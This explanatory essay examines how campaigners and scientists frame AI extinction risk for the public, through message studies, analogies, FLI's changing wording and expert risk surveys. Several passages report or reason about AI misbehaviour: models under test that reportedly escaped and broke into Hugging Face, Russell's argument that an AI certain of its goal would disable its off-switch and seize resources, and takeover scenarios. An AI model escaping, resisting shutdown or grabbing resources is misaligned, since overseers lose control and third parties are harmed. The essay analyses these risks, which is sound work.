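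Engagious recommends telling people about AI in a particular order:

1. Present problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident.
3. Future dangers, first from people misusing AI and then from AI acting by itself.
4. Specific laws, such as testing, reporting of incidents and an off-switch.

The order is plausible, but Engagious began with the idea of opening on present problems and did not report trying the reverse. The focus groups show that such a script can work after some rewriting, but not that it works better than one that begins with the escaped models.

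### Everyday worries or extinction first?

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigns should begin with jobs and children, because they believe voters are most likely to make AI a priority when the dangers are close to home. They compare AI with the environment, where separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy eventually grew into one political cause. If parents demand new laws after a chatbot contributes to a suicide, those laws could include testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against much greater dangers.

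People are organising around local worries. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on an online forum, counts more than 800 community groups opposing data centres in 49 American states, more than double the number at the start of the year. No campaign about extinction has nearly as many local branches.

But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that such a campaign might not help with catastrophic risk, and could end with only age limits on chatbots. A campaign about jobs seems less likely to help than one about children. A law that makes companies test whether their chatbots harm teenagers gives regulators some practice at checking AI for other dangers. A law on retraining or redundancy pay does not, because a safe and obedient AI system could still put people out of work.

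Soares makes the opposite case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written a few months before his book came out. He thinks listeners notice whether a speaker is embarrassed, and are more likely to take extinction seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat rather than a shameful belief. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that might start within three years.

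Soares also thinks that a mild demand can make a grave warning less believable. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By Soares's account, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend who helped draft the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it was too timid, because politicians took it for an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry. He asks why supporters who really expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He accepts that the veto fits both explanations.

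Soares's main evidence is the response to the book. He and his colleagues approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares admits that famous people he had no connection with mostly didn't reply, and that most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book in private. The response is encouraging for MIRI, but it came from people who had agreed to look at a whole book, so it is weak evidence of how voters react to one sentence on a phone.

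So the two sides may each be right about a different audience. An official or a general can spend an evening on the argument and ask questions, much as the Harvard audience did. Trippenbach and colleagues tested people who saw a line of text among three others. No study has randomly assigned similar people to hear either the full argument about extinction or an equally full one about jobs or children, then asked them months later what they thought and whether they had done anything about it.

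The choice of message also depends on what a campaign wants. Engagious found that people supported its proposed laws whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those laws may not need to frighten people. Support for a ban on more powerful AI seems more limited. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that 78 per cent preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation and 63 per cent preferred a ban to no regulation, but 66 per cent preferred the standards to the ban. The institute campaigns for regulation, so its exact figures deserve some caution. MIRI wants the ban, and is unlikely to get it unless it convinces people that standards would not be enough to keep them alive.

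Choosing a message is also a matter of honesty. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs is using other people's worries to reach a different goal, and a union member who finds out may feel used. FLI mostly avoids this problem by putting both subjects in the same public declaration.

Advice from other fields does not clearly favour either side. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people could design AI differently. The advice is based on interviews, group discussions and experiments with 8,255 American adults, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*. The institute focuses mainly on bias and fairness, but its point about inevitability could also apply to extinction. A blunt warning can still present disaster as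 avoidable, as the "if" does in the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### After September 2026

Coxon's post weakened one of the claims behind the case for focusing on everyday worries. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" existential risk. Ten months later, Coxon's post about existential risk drew enormous attention. Lambert remarked that the opinions about AI that had reached the general public were some of the most extreme.

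The rest of Trippenbach and colleagues' theory holds up better. They thought people needed a real event to connect the danger with, as the audience of *The Day After* had Hiroshima. The Hugging Face incident, though far less terrible, may have given Coxon's readers such an event. If so, extinction became easier to talk about for the reason they would have predicted. They tested their messages before the incident, and people might rank the messages differently now.

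Attention also doesn't necessarily change people's priorities. In the CBS News poll published ten days after Coxon's post, Americans were still concerned that AI would take jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues polled people about what would make them act, which view counts cannot measure.

Parents may not see the risk to their children and the risk of extinction as separate concerns. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes parents who took the September warnings as a threat to their own children and wondered whether AI might end humanity before those children grew up. Trippenbach and colleagues treated children and existential risk as separate themes, so their scores cannot show how well a message combining the two would work. Gretta Duleba had already linked the two in MIRI's 2024 plan.

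The plain message also provoked a backlash. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how accounts on X began accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston, himself an AI safety advocate, thinks industry insiders encouraged the attacks. A campaign about chatbots and teenagers would also make enemies in the industry, but they would find it harder to call the danger imaginary.

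MIRI has continued with the plain message. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign about extinction with the agency Don't Panic, including a video for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. On the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the video says superintelligence threatens everything we love without saying why or explaining the word, which viewers might confuse with President Trump's new name for ordinary AI. Another user replied that plenty of people already distrusted AI companies and had heard the idea that AI might kill everyone.

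Which messages change what people think depends on how much they remember of the September news about Hugging Face. People who followed it may need only a reminder. The video will teach others little, because most people already believed its message that human extinction would be bad.

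## How should the central question be put to people who are not experts?

Someone who explains AI risk to the public has to choose which question to ask. If asked whether machines will turn evil, most people will think of a film and answer no. If asked whether machines will become conscious, they will find that philosophers have no agreed answer. When the question is when superintelligence will arrive, people can accept the danger and still put off thinking about it until the date is closer.

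Scientists such as Russell and Tegmark have tried to replace these questions with one about competence, asking what would happen if a machine became very good at pursuing a goal that nobody wants it to pursue. More recently, FLI and others have added political questions about who will control the machines, whether anyone should build them, and who gets to decide. People don't need technical knowledge to have a view on who should decide. But whether anyone should build superintelligence depends partly on how dangerous it would be, so people still need an answer to the question about competence.

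### From malice to competence

Tegmark's list of myths in the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* is the best-known attempt to steer readers away from the wrong questions.

| Myth | Tegmark's correction | His example |
|---|---|---|
| We know superhuman AI will come this century, or we know it won't | Experts disagree, so nobody knows | The founders of AI expected a significant advance from one summer's work in 1956 |
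| Only people who know little about AI worry about it | Leading researchers worry too | Russell's audience in Puerto Rico laughed when he mentioned this belief |
| Safety research is hugely controversial | Modest spending makes sense if the risk is more than negligible | Home insurance |
| Machines will turn evil | They may be competent and have the wrong goals | People who build a dam flood an anthill without hating ants |
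| Machines will become conscious, and that is the danger | What matters is what a machine does | A driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything |
| Machines can't have goals | They can behave as if they were aiming at something | A heat-seeking missile |
| Robots are the main concern | An AI system needs only an internet connection | It could pay people to do things for it |
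| Machines can't control people | Intelligence makes control possible | People control tigers by being smarter |
| Worried people think superhuman AI is only years away | Most of them expect it to take decades | The median guess in Puerto Rico was 2045 |

The shift from malice to competence matters most because it lets readers reject the idea of an evil robot without rejecting the warning. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter had already linked intelligence to "the ability to make good decisions, plans, or inferences", wording that leaves out feelings.

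The anthill analogy shows that indifference is enough to cause harm, but not that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. Dam builders have never tried to make themselves care about ants, whereas AI developers put a lot of effort into making their systems care about people. That effort may fail, but readers who remember only the analogy won't know about it.

Home insurance was a good comparison when FLI wanted money for research, but it works less well for a ban on superintelligence. If superintelligence could cure diseases, a ban would mean giving up far more than a modest insurance premium, so it needs a stronger argument than that the risk is more than negligible.

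The last correction is out of date. Coxon warned of extinction by the end of the decade, and ControlAI says superintelligence could arrive before 2030. A newcomer who reads the list on FLI's website today would conclude that FLI's allies are exceptions or have fallen for a myth. The first correction holds up better because experts still disagree.

People with very different opinions about AI risk write lists of myths. Business Communication Network's *5 Myths about the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes a passage that treats the warnings as a myth and attributes them to "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance". In 2025 an article from UniSC, an Australian university, listed five "comforting" myths, starting with the belief that human-level AI is just science fiction. A list of myths suits plain misunderstandings, such as the belief that the warnings are about robots,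 but on a disputed subject it lets an author present an opinion as a correction.

### King Midas and the cat

Russell's favourite illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Conn (2016) gives a household version in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*. You ask a robot to cook a tasty, high-protein dinner but have forgotten to buy meat, so it cooks your cat. It does this without malice, because nobody told it that the cat was worth more as a pet than as food.

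Adding a rule about cats wouldn't be enough, because the robot would also need rules about the goldfish, the neighbour's rabbit and everything else that people value. Designers of self-driving cars have met the same difficulty, according to Quanta Magazine (2020). Very safe cars brake so often that their passengers feel sick, and the computer scientist Dorsa Sadigh has often been stuck behind one that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. FLI's page on benefits and risks describes the opposite mistake, in which a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible delivers its passenger covered in vomit. Both cars make their passengers sick, so switching between caution and speed doesn't solve the problem.

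A more capable machine can make a badly stated goal more harmful. Suppose a family gives a machine £100 a week to keep the house as warm as possible, but forgets to mention food. A less capable machine finds only £60 worth of useful heating, which leaves £40 for food. A more capable one finds a way to turn the last £40 into warmth, and the family goes hungry. Russell explained in a 2014 essay that when a goal covers only some of the things people care about, a system that pursues it hard will often push the others to extremes.

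A powerful machine would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Russell points out in a set of lecture slides that it would also have a reason to acquire more resources. The heating machine, for example, could warm the house further if it had the family's savings.

Russell's solution is to build machines that are unsure what people want and learn it by watching them. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would start making it for her. It would treat her requests as fallible evidence of what she wants. Conn quotes Russell on how such a robot would answer Midas: "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?"

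This uncertainty could also give a robot a reason to leave its off-switch alone. Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 60 per cent chance of doing its owner 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm.

- If it goes ahead without asking, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it announces the plan, and the owner switches it off whenever the plan is harmful, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

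The robot does better by its owner's standards if it lets her stop it. But if it is certain that the plan would do 10 units of good, asking her can't improve the result. If she wrongly stops one good plan in ten, asking lowers the expected good to 9 units. A robot that is sure of its goal therefore has a reason to disable the switch. The protection weakens as the robot learns and becomes more confident, which is a serious limitation for a machine that is supposed to keep learning.

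The Midas story helps because people can follow it without knowing any mathematics or believing in evil machines, and because Russell can then describe a possible remedy. He has worked to reach a general audience. He told BBC News (*Reith Lectures*) that his first drafts of the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures were "much too pointy-headed". The interview's headline still included the words "why people should be scared".

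But the Midas story misleads people about how engineers make today's AI. It suggests that somebody writes a goal into the machine and could avoid disaster by writing it more carefully. Engineers train a chatbot instead, and if you ask one for a high-protein recipe, it will not suggest cooking the family cat. Understanding what people want is different from wanting it too, and this is the best reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has asked why a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too stupid to understand a simple request. A tobacco executive can know that smokers want to live and still sell them cigarettes. The Midas story doesn't illustrate this difference, so the comparison with sweeteners in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a better choice.

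The Midas story also involves only one man's wishes, while AI systems serve many people who want incompatible things. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* objects that human nature resists any attempt to reduce the many to one. Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field wanted to give machines a single universal set of values. His reply answers the charge that he would impose his own morality on everyone, but it leaves open who decides what a machine should do when one neighbour wants a motorway and another wants a quiet garden.

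### Bombs, gorillas and a tiger cub

The 2023 CAIS statement listed the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This comparison gets the scale right and reminds people that governments already spend money preparing for disasters that may never happen. It also suggests that countries need to cooperate, since no country can protect itself alone against any of the three.

AI is less like nuclear weapons and viruses in how it could cause harm. An AI system could plan and act on its own, whereas a nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody launches it and a virus can't plan. AI is also much harder to give up, because millions of people find it useful every day, while nobody profits from setting off a bomb. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but anyone who steals an AI model can copy it in minutes. These differences don't refute the CAIS statement, which compares only how urgent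 the dangers are. They matter more when campaigners propose controlling AI with a treaty like those for nuclear weapons.

Russell uses nuclear history for a different purpose. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against trusting experts who call something impossible, but it doesn't show which of today's experts are making the same mistake. Other experts have promised things too soon, and Tegmark's list of these includes flying cars and fusion power plants.

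Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* compares people to gorillas. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to humans too, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans choose to do. The comparison shows that one species can lose control of its future to another without war or hatred on either side. "If you make something that's smarter than you, you might have a problem," Russell said, making the point more directly, in the AI Podcast episode *Stuart Russell*.

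But AI developers design, train and test their systems, which gorillas never did with humans. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that such fears confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolution gave to some social animals but engineers need not give to machines. Human power also depends as much on shared knowledge as on individual intelligence, and a person alone in the jungle is no match for a gorilla. This last point may not be very reassuring, because AI agents can also share knowledge and work in large groups.

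Hinton prefers to compare AI to a tiger cub. In a television interview in April 2025, he said humanity is like somebody with a very cute cub who can't be sure that it won't want to kill them when it grows up. The comparison is useful because it shows that a system that is harmless now may not stay harmless, and that its owner has to act while it is still small. But people know what adult tigers are like, and nobody knows what future AI will be like. The comparison also brings back the idea that AI might want to kill people, which Tegmark had tried to remove from the discussion.

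Hinton and Tegmark both use tigers to explain AI risk, but they draw opposite lessons. Tegmark uses them to show that the smarter species controls the stronger one. In Hinton's comparison, AI is the tiger, so anyone who takes it literally might conclude that people will contain AI as zookeepers contain tigers. Hinton, however, expects AI to be much smarter than its keepers. Later in 2025 he proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts, because the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said this was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, the ability of people to make their own decisions.

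Mustafa Suleyman suggested in a 2024 talk that people should think of AI as something like a new digital species. Hawking and his co-authors had made a similar comparison with aliens ten years earlier. Both comparisons remind people that AI may work very differently from a human mind. But calling AI a species leaves out the companies that own AI systems and the managers, Suleyman among them, who decide what to train and when to release it. By August 2025, Suleyman was urging developers to build AI for people rather than to be a person.

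### Machines that "want" and "lie"

People readily see minds, even where there are none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move on a screen and saw chases, fights and escapes. Users of ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy. Language models converse far better than ELIZA did, and knowing that they are software may not stop people from responding to them as if they had minds.

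Grammar may add to this, because in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker who means something by it. Freire and colleagues note that experts talk this way too, and can end up assuming that chatbots understand when that is the question they are arguing about. Their article surveys ideas rather than systematically reviewing evidence, and it deals mostly with people who use chatbots. For people who read about AI, the best evidence is the experiment by Hou and colleagues, in which describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to readers' beliefs.

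Banning such words completely would make explanations worse. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals. Tegmark does this with the missile. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but whose objectives still come from people. OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* also accepts that human terms can be useful, provided nobody misrepresents the systems as human.

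Campaigners can follow that advice by describing what a system did before guessing at what it wanted. Saying "The AI wanted to escape" invites an argument about whether machines can want anything. Campaigners can avoid that argument by saying "The AI got out of its test and broke into another company's computers." The Future of Life Institute has not always been so careful. It titled a November 2026 podcast episode *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*. Such language was by then based on real incidents, but "rogue" still suggests a creature that has rebelled, which is close to the tabloid picture of AI that Tegmark once complained about.

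The question of whether machines could be conscious has also returned. Russell's Reith Lectures were about control, but their reviewer in Prospect (2021) wanted to know "what manner of machine mind we are building". FLI supports a ban on legal personhood for AI, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* adds that nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". That rule makes sense only if a machine could deserve personhood. People need to know whether a machine has feelings before they can decide how to treat it, though Tegmark is right that it can be dangerous without them.

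### A normal technology, or no mind at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think both the hopes and the fears mistakenly treat AI as a separate species. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find faults. They want society to use ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and security to better withstand accidents and misuse. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, as governments do with nuclear material, because this would concentrate power.

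"Normal" here means that people can stay in control, though a normal technology can still do great harm. This frame gives officials something to do now and corrects the habit of assuming that a new ability changes the world as soon as a laboratory announces it. Its weakness is that slow adoption protects people only from products. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, so customers' caution could not have prevented the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the remedy was better security, as some experts said at the time. The underlying disagreement is about whether such measures will still work against much more capable systems.

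Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of stories in which AI gradually takes over while people, like a frog in slowly heating water, fail to react. He thinks these stories leave out strikes, protests, new laws and the other ways people respond to changes they dislike. He borrows a historian's image of technology as a door. Inventors can open it, but people decide whether to walk through. Beliefs about the future can also change what happens. For example, customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A campaigner who asks only when superintelligence will arrive treats it as beyond human control, which may discourage people who could prevent it.

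Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025), arguing that it is a mistake to talk about machine minds at all. In their view, a chatbot is a "synthetic text extruding machine" that produces likely sequences of words, and readers supply the meaning, as people do when they see a face in a cloud. They think people who predict paradise and people who predict extinction both help companies sell their products by telling the public that a powerful mind is on its way.

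Research on ELIZA and its successors supports Bender and Hanna's point that people easily imagine a chatbot has a mind. Their account is much less convincing about what AI can do. A program can break into a company's computers whether or not it understands anything, and AI systems now solve mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Someone could accept everything Bender and Hanna say about minds and still worry about AI's abilities, which is why Tegmark wanted to keep the two subjects separate.

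### From "robust and beneficial" to "a human future"

The Future of Life Institute's formal mission is still to steer technology "towards benefiting life" (*Our mission*), but its public wording has changed much more.

| Year | FLI's words | What it asked for | What the wording assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Robust and beneficial" | More research | People will build advanced AI, and they roughly agree on what they want from it |
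| 2023 | "Out-of-control race" | A pause | Competition is driving the danger, and the companies could all stop together |
| 2025 | "Prohibition" | A ban with two conditions | Governments can define superintelligence and prevent it |
| 2026 | "A human future" | The same ban, with rules on children, work and power | People should keep certain roles and decisions, even if machines could do them well |

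The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has kept using the word "race" while its view of the problem has changed from human ignorance to competition, and then to the companies' whole purpose. Its page about benefits and risks describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. FLI said the best way to win this race was "not to impede" the technology but to speed up the wisdom. In its 2023 pause letter, FLI instead described laboratories racing each other to build "ever more powerful digital minds", and said people must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The 2026 declaration describes a "race to replace" people as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs.

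The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also largely stopped using the word "minds". Its *Statement on Superintelligence* opens by praising "innovative AI tools", and the declaration promises tools that people can trust and control. This language is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. It also makes it easier for FLI to support AI while opposing superintelligence than when it called both "minds".

People who demand a ban assume that a technology can be stopped before it exists. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) denies this, calling the proposal a futile attempt to halt "the march of technological progress". Jedlička would answer that progress does not happen by itself. In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute wanted to "close the gates" on both AGI and superintelligence, but the October statement covers only superintelligence.

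By 2026 FLI was giving the public something to support as well as something to fear. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre opened the New Orleans meeting that January by saying he was excited about a pro-human future. Space War reported that Tegmark called the declaration "a better path". Journalists did not always describe FLI's cause in these positive terms. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, covered FLI's advertisements under a headline about a blitz "against AI", although the campaign called for regulation.

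The frame of replacement and dignity has an advantage over the Midas story because it covers cases where a machine does exactly what its owner wants. If the owner wants to dismiss the staff and sell artificial friends to lonely children, the machine hasn't failed in the way the Midas story warns about, but many people would still object. They can object without believing that AI will ever be superintelligent, so a union that stresses the limitations of AI can take the same side as scientists who fear its power.

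The word "replace" covers too much. A dishwasher replaces a person at the sink, and few people feel less human for it. Somebody has to say which tasks matter to human dignity, and a priest, a nurse and a programmer may disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) avoided this problem by offering an easy choice. The polling firm showed 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements. According to the declaration's summary, 80 per cent chose to keep humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and 10 per cent chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Neither statement combined rapid progress with strong oversight.

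The new frame can also replace the original warning. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, accused AI companies of selling "companions for children" and "replacement for workers", and of forcing data centres on communities. He did not mention superintelligence or losing control. Since 2023, FLI has asked for the public to have a say in how far AI goes, and its proposed ban on superintelligence would end only with "strong public buy-in". But voters who have heard only about chatbots and data centres would have little basis for deciding whether to lift it.

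## How certain should a scientist sound when experts disagree?

Scientists disagree widely about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. Some of the most distinguished think the danger is negligible, while others expect everyone to die unless governments stop the technology. A scientist who speaks to the public can give a personal estimate, sign a short statement that leaves out the differences, or describe the disagreement itself.

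### From an asteroid to near certainty

People in the AI industry often express their view as a p(doom), a personal estimate of the risk. The figures for Bengio and Amodei below come from a treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Less likely than an asteroid | Human extinction |
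| Yoshua Bengio | 20% (2023) | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20% (April 2025) | AI taking over |
| Dario Amodei | 10 to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% (September 2026) | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Near certainty (2025) | Everyone dying if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's |

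These people are answering different questions. An AI takeover might leave people alive. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while Bengio's has no end date. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain only about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence. Someone who is 98 per cent sure that it would kill everyone, but sees an even chance that governments will prevent it from being built, has a p(doom) of 49 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also warns that people define "doom" differently and make different assumptions about how AI will develop.

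Details are easily lost when others repeat a figure. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but soon gives the deadline as 2030, which is closer to Coxon's. Even specialists make such mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects experts' predictions, once reported a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had asked its panel what share of the panel would later say progress had been rapid. It corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

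In 2024 Hinton said that he personally put the risk above 50 per cent, but told people 10 to 20 per cent because many others he knew thought it was lower. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50 per cent without mentioning the adjustment. It is sensible to move towards the opinions of well-informed colleagues, who may have noticed something you missed, but if every scientist published only an adjusted figure, the public would think they agreed more than they do. Giving both figures, as Hinton did, is more informative, though few reporters will have room for both. In the television interview in which he compared AI to a tiger cub, he called his 10 to 20 per cent figure "just a wild guess".

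Bengio has more recently argued that the exact figure hardly matters, telling The Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. A few months later he said he had become much more optimistic, because he thought his research had found a way to build safer systems. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

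### Judgements and measurements

LeCun's comparison with an asteroid is useful because scientists have a much better basis for estimating the danger from asteroids than from AI. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) also reports that the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes is probably below 1 in 870,000, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived.

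Scientists cannot observe superintelligence or count past cases of it, so a p(doom) is a judgement, as Shendruk stresses. She argues that Hubinger's 10 per cent "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. The criticism is fair if people mistake the figure for a measurement. But LeCun's figure has no data behind it either, so the lack of data is no reason to prefer his.

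Before an American particle collider opened, several physicists also disagreed about the chance that its experiments would destroy the Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that their estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million, a 500-fold difference, although physicists understood colliders far better than anyone understands future AI.

People who make such estimates can be judged partly by how well they have predicted nearer events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 88 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among AI experts. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' record should give their estimate some weight, but they earned it mostly on questions about politics and economics whose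 answers were known within a year or two.

AI researchers have also made large mistakes about their own field. In October 2023, respondents to an AI Impacts survey thought it would probably take more than ten years for AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI solved one in less than three years. Like Rutherford's mistake about atomic energy, this is a reason to distrust experts who say a breakthrough must be far away, but it isn't evidence about whether superintelligence would be deadly.

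### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* shows whether the famous experts' views are typical. For this survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. They randomly gave each person one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

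| Question | Median answer | Share answering about 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause this? | 5% | 47% |
| How likely is a failure to control AI to cause this? | 10% | 51% |
| How likely is AI to cause this within 100 years? | 5% | 41% |

The first two medians can't both be right. A failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Psychologists have found that people make the same mistake on many other subjects, because a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category and so feels more probable. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, though, because most people answer in round numbers, and a slight change of opinion can make the median jump, as it did at the Harvard talk.

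Wording had even larger effects elsewhere in the survey. Some researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task, while others gave the probability for particular years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, compared with 34 for the second. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

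Kestin and Soares report a mean of 16.2 per cent for the first question about extinction, more than three times the median. Suppose five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 13 and 60 per cent. Their median is 5 per cent and their mean is 16.2. If the most worried researcher answers 95 instead of 60, the mean rises to 23.2 and the median stays at 5.

The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean gives more weight to a very worried minority, which is reasonable for a government that doesn't know which researchers are right and wants to prepare for every possibility. A campaigner who says "AI researchers put the risk at 16 per cent" is misleading people, because most of them put it much lower. A critic who says that most researchers are not worried would also mislead people. Of the 2,778 researchers, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these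 optimists still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Only 15 per cent of those invited took part, and the most obvious possibility is that worried researchers were keener to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that researchers who had hardly thought about superintelligence also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners produced the result, but it also means that many answers came from people who had spent little time on the question.

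### What researchers worry about most

A larger survey seems to contradict this one. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They chose not to ask for probabilities because they think doing so hides researchers' uncertainty and treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Instead, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk. About 11 per cent named malicious use, 10 per cent misuse and 9 per cent misinformation. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, and some of them may have had the same reasons as Hinton.

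The two results are compatible, because researchers, like the public, can be concerned about extinction and still put other problems first. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, but a question about their single greatest worry can't show how they see everything else. The responses analysed also amount to only about 4 per cent of the 99,516 people invited.

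Campaigners can accurately say either that half of researchers see at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction or that 3 per cent of researchers worry most about extinction. A scientist who wants to be trusted should be willing to mention whichever figure is less convenient.

### Newer forecasts

The most informative recent figures separate the danger of AI from the speed of its progress. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities.

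| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Suppose two experts consider only these scenarios and both accept the estimates in the last row, 10 per cent for rapid progress and 2 per cent for slow. The first expert thinks rapid progress is 90 per cent likely, so her overall estimate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 per cent. The second thinks it is 10 per cent likely and arrives at 2.8 per cent. They disagree only about how fast AI is improving, although they sound as though they disagree about whether it is dangerous. Explaining the source of their disagreement would help the public much more than reporting the two totals.

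The panel gave its answers before the Hugging Face incident. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35 per cent had preferred slower progress and 39 per cent faster. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but wanting caution is no longer unusual in the field.

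### "Big bang, low bar"

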